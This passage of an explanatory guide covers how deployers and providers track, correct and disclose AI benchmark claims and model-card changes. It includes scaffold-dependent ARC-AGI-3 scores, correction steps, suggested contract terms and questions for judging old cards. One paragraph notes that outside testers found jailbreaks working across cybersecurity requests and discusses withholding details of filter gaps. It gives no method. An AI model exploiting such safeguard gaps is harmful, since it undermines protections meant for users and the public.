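Other people may repeat a claim without its test conditions, and every copy then has to be corrected. ARC Prize ran Astra in two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models figure out how unfamiliar games work. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. It scored 99.9% in OpenAI's scaffold, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

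Many news reports compared 99.9% with 7.8%. The technology news site TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had made this comparison without mentioning the different scaffolds, and gave the fair comparison of 62.7% with 7.8%. ARC Prize had published both Astra results on launch day, so the original source needed no correction. It has since decided to show the two results side by side, which makes it harder for others to copy one without the other.

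A deployer can prepare for this by adding a field to its claim record that lists every place where the claim appears. Suppose the shop's provider corrects a result for the model behind the assistant, and the shop's own re-test in February then gives 76% instead of 82%. The correction would pass through these steps:

1. The provider publishes a dated notice that names the affected snapshots, and emails the deployers that use them.
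2. The owner of the shop's claim marks the 82% figure as untested and orders the re-test.
3. When the result arrives, the marketing team replaces the figure on the sales page and tells any partners who have copied it.
4. The support team rewrites the help text, including the advice on when to ask a person.
5. A developer removes the old figure from the system prompt, so that the assistant doesn't repeat it, and runs the quick regression set because the prompt has changed.
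6. The shop contacts customers who may have lost money because of a wrong answer.

Most users don't need a message when a published figure changes by a few percentage points. But if the assistant told 60 customers that they had 30 days to return an item when they had only 14, correcting the figure on the sales page doesn't help them. The shop has to find those conversations and honour the longer period. The FTC's settlement with Workado required the company to tell customers as well as stop making the claim.

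If the sales page and help text both load the approved sentence from a single file, some of these steps are no longer needed. Editing that file won't change printed brochures, old news articles or screenshots. Claims that include a month and a version do less damage there, because later readers can at least see how old they are.

### What to ask for in a contract

Facchini reviewed the public contract terms of five providers and found no promise to keep models stable or to give notice of changes to them. A deployer with enough bargaining power should therefore ask the provider to accept specific duties. The periods below are suggestions.

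| Subject | What the provider should promise |
|---|---|
| Identity | Return the exact snapshot name with every answer, and record every change to an alias |
| Planned changes | Give 30 days' notice of changes to the snapshot, filters, routing, built-in tools or default effort |
| Urgent safety fixes | Make them at once, and inform the deployer within two working days |
| Retirement | Give at least 90 days' notice, with the old and new versions both available during that time |
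| Corrected results | Send the old value, the new value, the reason and the affected versions |
| Testing | Allow the deployer to test its own product and publish the results |
| Failed re-test | Let the deployer keep the old version for longer or leave without a penalty |

The shop runs a full re-test every three months, so with 90 days' notice, at least one scheduled test should fall before the old model is retired. Having both versions available matters as much as the notice, because the shop can't run a paired comparison once the old model is gone. A bank that needs several months to approve a new model should ask for more notice.

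The exception for urgent fixes is necessary because a provider that has found a dangerous gap in a filter shouldn't leave it open for 30 days. After the fix, the deployer still needs to know that the filter is stricter, because it may now block harmless requests.

A small company will usually have to accept the standard terms, but it can still choose a provider or host that documents its versions well, subscribe to the release notes, and rely more on its own probes and scheduled tests.

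### Objections to sending more notices

A deployer that received an alert for every edit to a model's card would soon stop reading the alerts and could miss the important ones. In July 2026, the tracker ConductAtlas counted 251 changed sentences in Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5. Apart from a new changelog, the changes were mostly corrections to spacing, punctuation and page breaks, and the safety findings appeared unchanged. ConductAtlas also logged a new version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card when only the links to recent articles had changed.

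A provider can record every change in a public log but email deployers only about those that could affect a claim, a safeguard or a test condition. Each email should begin with the affected claim and what the deployer needs to do. Users need even fewer messages, mainly when they may have acted on a wrong answer or when the product can now do something risky on their behalf.

Some details would help attackers, such as a notice that a biology filter misses requests in a certain format, published before the provider has fixed it. OpenAI withheld its detailed biological threat scenarios from the GPT-5.6 card for this reason but shared them with selected outside organizations. The same card disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity requests, often within hours, and expected to find more. This told readers that the safeguard was imperfect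 without explaining how to defeat it. A provider can handle corrections similarly by fixing the gap first, privately warning the deployers most at risk, and publishing the technical details later or not at all.

Commercial secrecy justifies withholding less than companies may claim. A rival could learn something from a training method or a full system prompt, but very little from a notice that a provider changed its search tool on March 3 and that an accuracy score measured before then no longer applies. If even the type of change is sensitive, the provider can still mark the score as untested and give the date of the change. A company that publishes corrections may look more careless than a rival that publishes none, so buyers should not assume that a card without a change log is free of mistakes.

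### Questions for judging an old card

If public documents don't show which version the developer tested or which one the product uses, the card is evidence only about a past system. An outsider can check with these questions:

- Which exact snapshot did the developer test, and does the product still use it?
- Has the developer published an addendum, a release note or a newer card for a model with the same name?
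- Do the system prompt, tools, scaffold, filters and reasoning effort in the test match those in the product?
- If the developer has revised the score, does it give the old value, the date and the reason?
- Do the scores for two models come from the same test, run for the same card, with the versions identified?
- If the developer claims that the system cannot do something, when did anyone last try, and with which tools?
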